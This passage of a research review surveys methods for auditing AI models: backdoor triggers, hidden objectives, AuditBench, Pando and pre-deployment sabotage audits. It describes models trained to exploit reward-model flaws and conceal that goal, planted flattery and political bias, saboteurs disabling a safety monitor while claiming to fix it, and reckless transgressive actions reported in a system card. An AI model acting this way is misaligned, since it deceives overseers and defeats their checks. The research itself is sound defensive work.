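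They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a flawed classifier was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. With a warning, the median fell to 2 with TCAV results and stayed at 3 with the other explanations. Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only TCAV combined with a warning led them to reject the classifier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score the methods and argues that some may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

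### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier. One made it label pictures with a smiley sticker as bullfrogs, and another made it label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. The team first ran 16 attribution methods on images that contained a sticker trigger. Most struggled to locate the sticker better than a simple program that marks edges.

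The team then tested nine tools that generate or assemble images to push the network towards a chosen class. An auditor can use these tools without any examples of the trigger. For each tool, 100 people looked at the resulting images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. No tool helped them succeed more than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools and did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

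Casper and colleagues recommend using several tools because it is hard to predict which will work on a given trigger, not because disagreement among them might reveal tampering. A participant could ignore eight uninformative pictures if the ninth looked like a fork, so using several tools helped by covering more possibilities. Disagreement would have been a poor warning of tampering, since even the best tools produced visibly different images of the same backdoor.

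These results are now mainly of historical interest. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reports entries that beat the previous best score of 49%, and *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) added triggers that people cannot see.

More recently, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared an attribution-based detector with detectors that look for unusual activations in language models. On a simple trigger, both kinds had an AUC above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well. The activation detectors did worse on a trigger that depended on context, while the attribution detector was nearly perfect on every backdoor, including one designed to evade activation detectors. The two kinds of detector must therefore have disagreed on some inputs, as the hypothesis about comparing families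 predicts. But the paper scored them separately, and comparing them could add little to a detector that is nearly perfect alone.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) tests ways to find backdoors in text classifiers. On one dataset, its best detector had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 for four kinds of backdoor, with false alarms on 3% to 4% of clean inputs. The attackers in this test had not adapted to the detector. The test compares complete detectors, so it doesn't isolate how much disagreement between two explanations would contribute to detection.

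### The 2025 auditing game

A backdoor has a definite trigger, but a language model could also have a hidden objective that affects many kinds of answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted such an objective in a model and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was.

The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe how the original team planted it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The team first trained the model on invented documents about 52 such flaws, including a preference for answers that recommend films. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of them, and finally taught it to conceal the objective when questioned. In the replication,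 the model also exploited the few flaws left out of the later training, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

Three of the four teams found the objective. In the original study, two techniques that used unusual prompts, such as having the model write the user's side of the conversation, revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. They almost never worked on the replicated model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then examined the replicated model with a sparse autoencoder. One feature was active when the model read the invented documents and also when it added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, habits that otherwise seemed unrelated. However, the researchers already knew the objective, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have led an auditing team to it.

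*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) had AI agents replay the original game using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Repeated attempts alone could explain much of this gain, since four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would succeed at least once 43% of the time.

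Interpretability and the data search were key to winning, but the agents used the tools one after another. In one example, an agent used an interpretability tool and found signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model's answers. This confirmation is good evidence because anyone can check the model's behaviour. Testing also makes a measure of disagreement unnecessary, since a false lead fails the test, although the auditor can't tell whether a failed lead was false or the test missed the behaviour.

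### Detection rates on many altered models

Because a game with one model shows little about which tools work in general, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, using two training methods for each. They then trained the models in two ways not to reveal these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

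| Tool added to ordinary chat | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer the auditor has begun, with the same help | 51.6% |
| No added tool | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text. Tools that examine or change activations helped with some models. Five such tools raised the average rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the developers had planted the behaviour through documents and used the weaker training against disclosure. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

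Honesty steering may have done so badly partly because the agent saw each answer with and without steering. Steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent noticed the difference and pursued false leads. This is the benchmark's closest example of using disagreement as a warning, and it made the audit less accurate.

The benchmark gave the agent only one extra tool at a time, so it didn't measure detection rates for combinations. Some tools seem to complement each other, though. With the test-conversation summaries, the agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, the summaries lowered the number of detections from 60 to 37. An auditor who ran one investigation with the summaries and another with chat alone could cover both behaviours. However, every model in the benchmark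 had a planted behaviour, so its detection rates don't measure false alarms, which matter most when tampering is rare.

Other studies also find that results depend on the planted flaw and how developers train it into the model. This is the main conclusion of *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent looked for biases planted in clinical models. All three interpretability methods helped it find racial bias, but steering lowered its success on age bias by 0.21.

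### A benchmark that could test disagreement

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled whether a model's explanation of its own decisions was true. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, using rules that depended on one to four of the fields. Some models learned to explain the true rule, some to give no explanation, and some to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of at most one tool, then predicted further decisions.

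| Added information | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, true explanation | Accuracy, false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching (a gradient-based relative of attribution patching) and the plain gradient helped even when the model's explanation was false, while the logit lens and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient scores mostly reflected whether the decision depended on a field. The logit lens mostly reflected the field's identity, regardless of the rule.

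They also prove a limit on what a tool can add for an ideal auditor:

Gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information (in nats) that the tool's output adds to what the auditor already knows about the model's next decision. If I is 0.02, the gain in accuracy is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. The same bound applies to a second tool if the first tool's output is counted as part of what the auditor already knows. A second tool that only repeats the first adds no information and cannot improve accuracy, as with the four matching explanations of the loan model.

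Combining tools helped only a little. An AI research agent tried 78 ways to improve the auditing agent, starting from a version that used both gradients and the model's explanation. The best version beat relevance patching by 1 to 2 points, a gain mostly within the margin of error.

None of these audits of language models set a threshold for disagreement between interpretability methods and measured the resulting detection and false-alarm rates. *Pando* has most of what such a test needs, because it includes models with true and false explanations. If a rule uses three fields, and a gradient method's top three contains two of them and one random other field, the overlap with a true explanation is 2/3. A false explanation cites three of the seven irrelevant fields, so it has a 3/7 chance of including the random one, and the expected overlap is (3/7) / 3, or 0.14. Low overlap would then be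 a useful warning of a false explanation. Zhong and colleagues did not run this test, and their models' developers had not also tried to distort the gradients.

### What developers rely on

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two others without that training. A researcher who did not know which were which identified all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100 automated test conversations per model. Two honest models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, since an audit that wrongly flagged half of such models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

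The decisive evidence came from behaviour, such as disabling a safety monitor while claiming to fix it. The automated summary identified only one saboteur. Reports on individual conversations had flagged the other two, but averaging hid this evidence, much as averaging heat maps can hide a conflict between methods. The test was easier than the 2025 game in one respect, because the saboteurs had not learned to conceal their actions.

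Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks, use interpretability alongside behavioural tests. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions to complete a task. It also reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive, which helps to interpret the behaviour.

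*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a more systematic check in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools looks for signs that the model treats a conversation as a test, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more, which the card reports for 43% of audit conversations, requires a link between the internal evidence and a specific choice the model makes. This cross-checks internal evidence against behaviour but doesn't record disagreement separately. Conversations with clear internal signs that seem unconnected to the model's actions score 2 to 5, the same range as those with weak evidence. cheema objects that the card gives little information about how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

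Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats the alignment assessment as only one of four reasons for concluding that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The others concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and the training of the current models. The report argues separately that other safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm if this conclusion were wrong.
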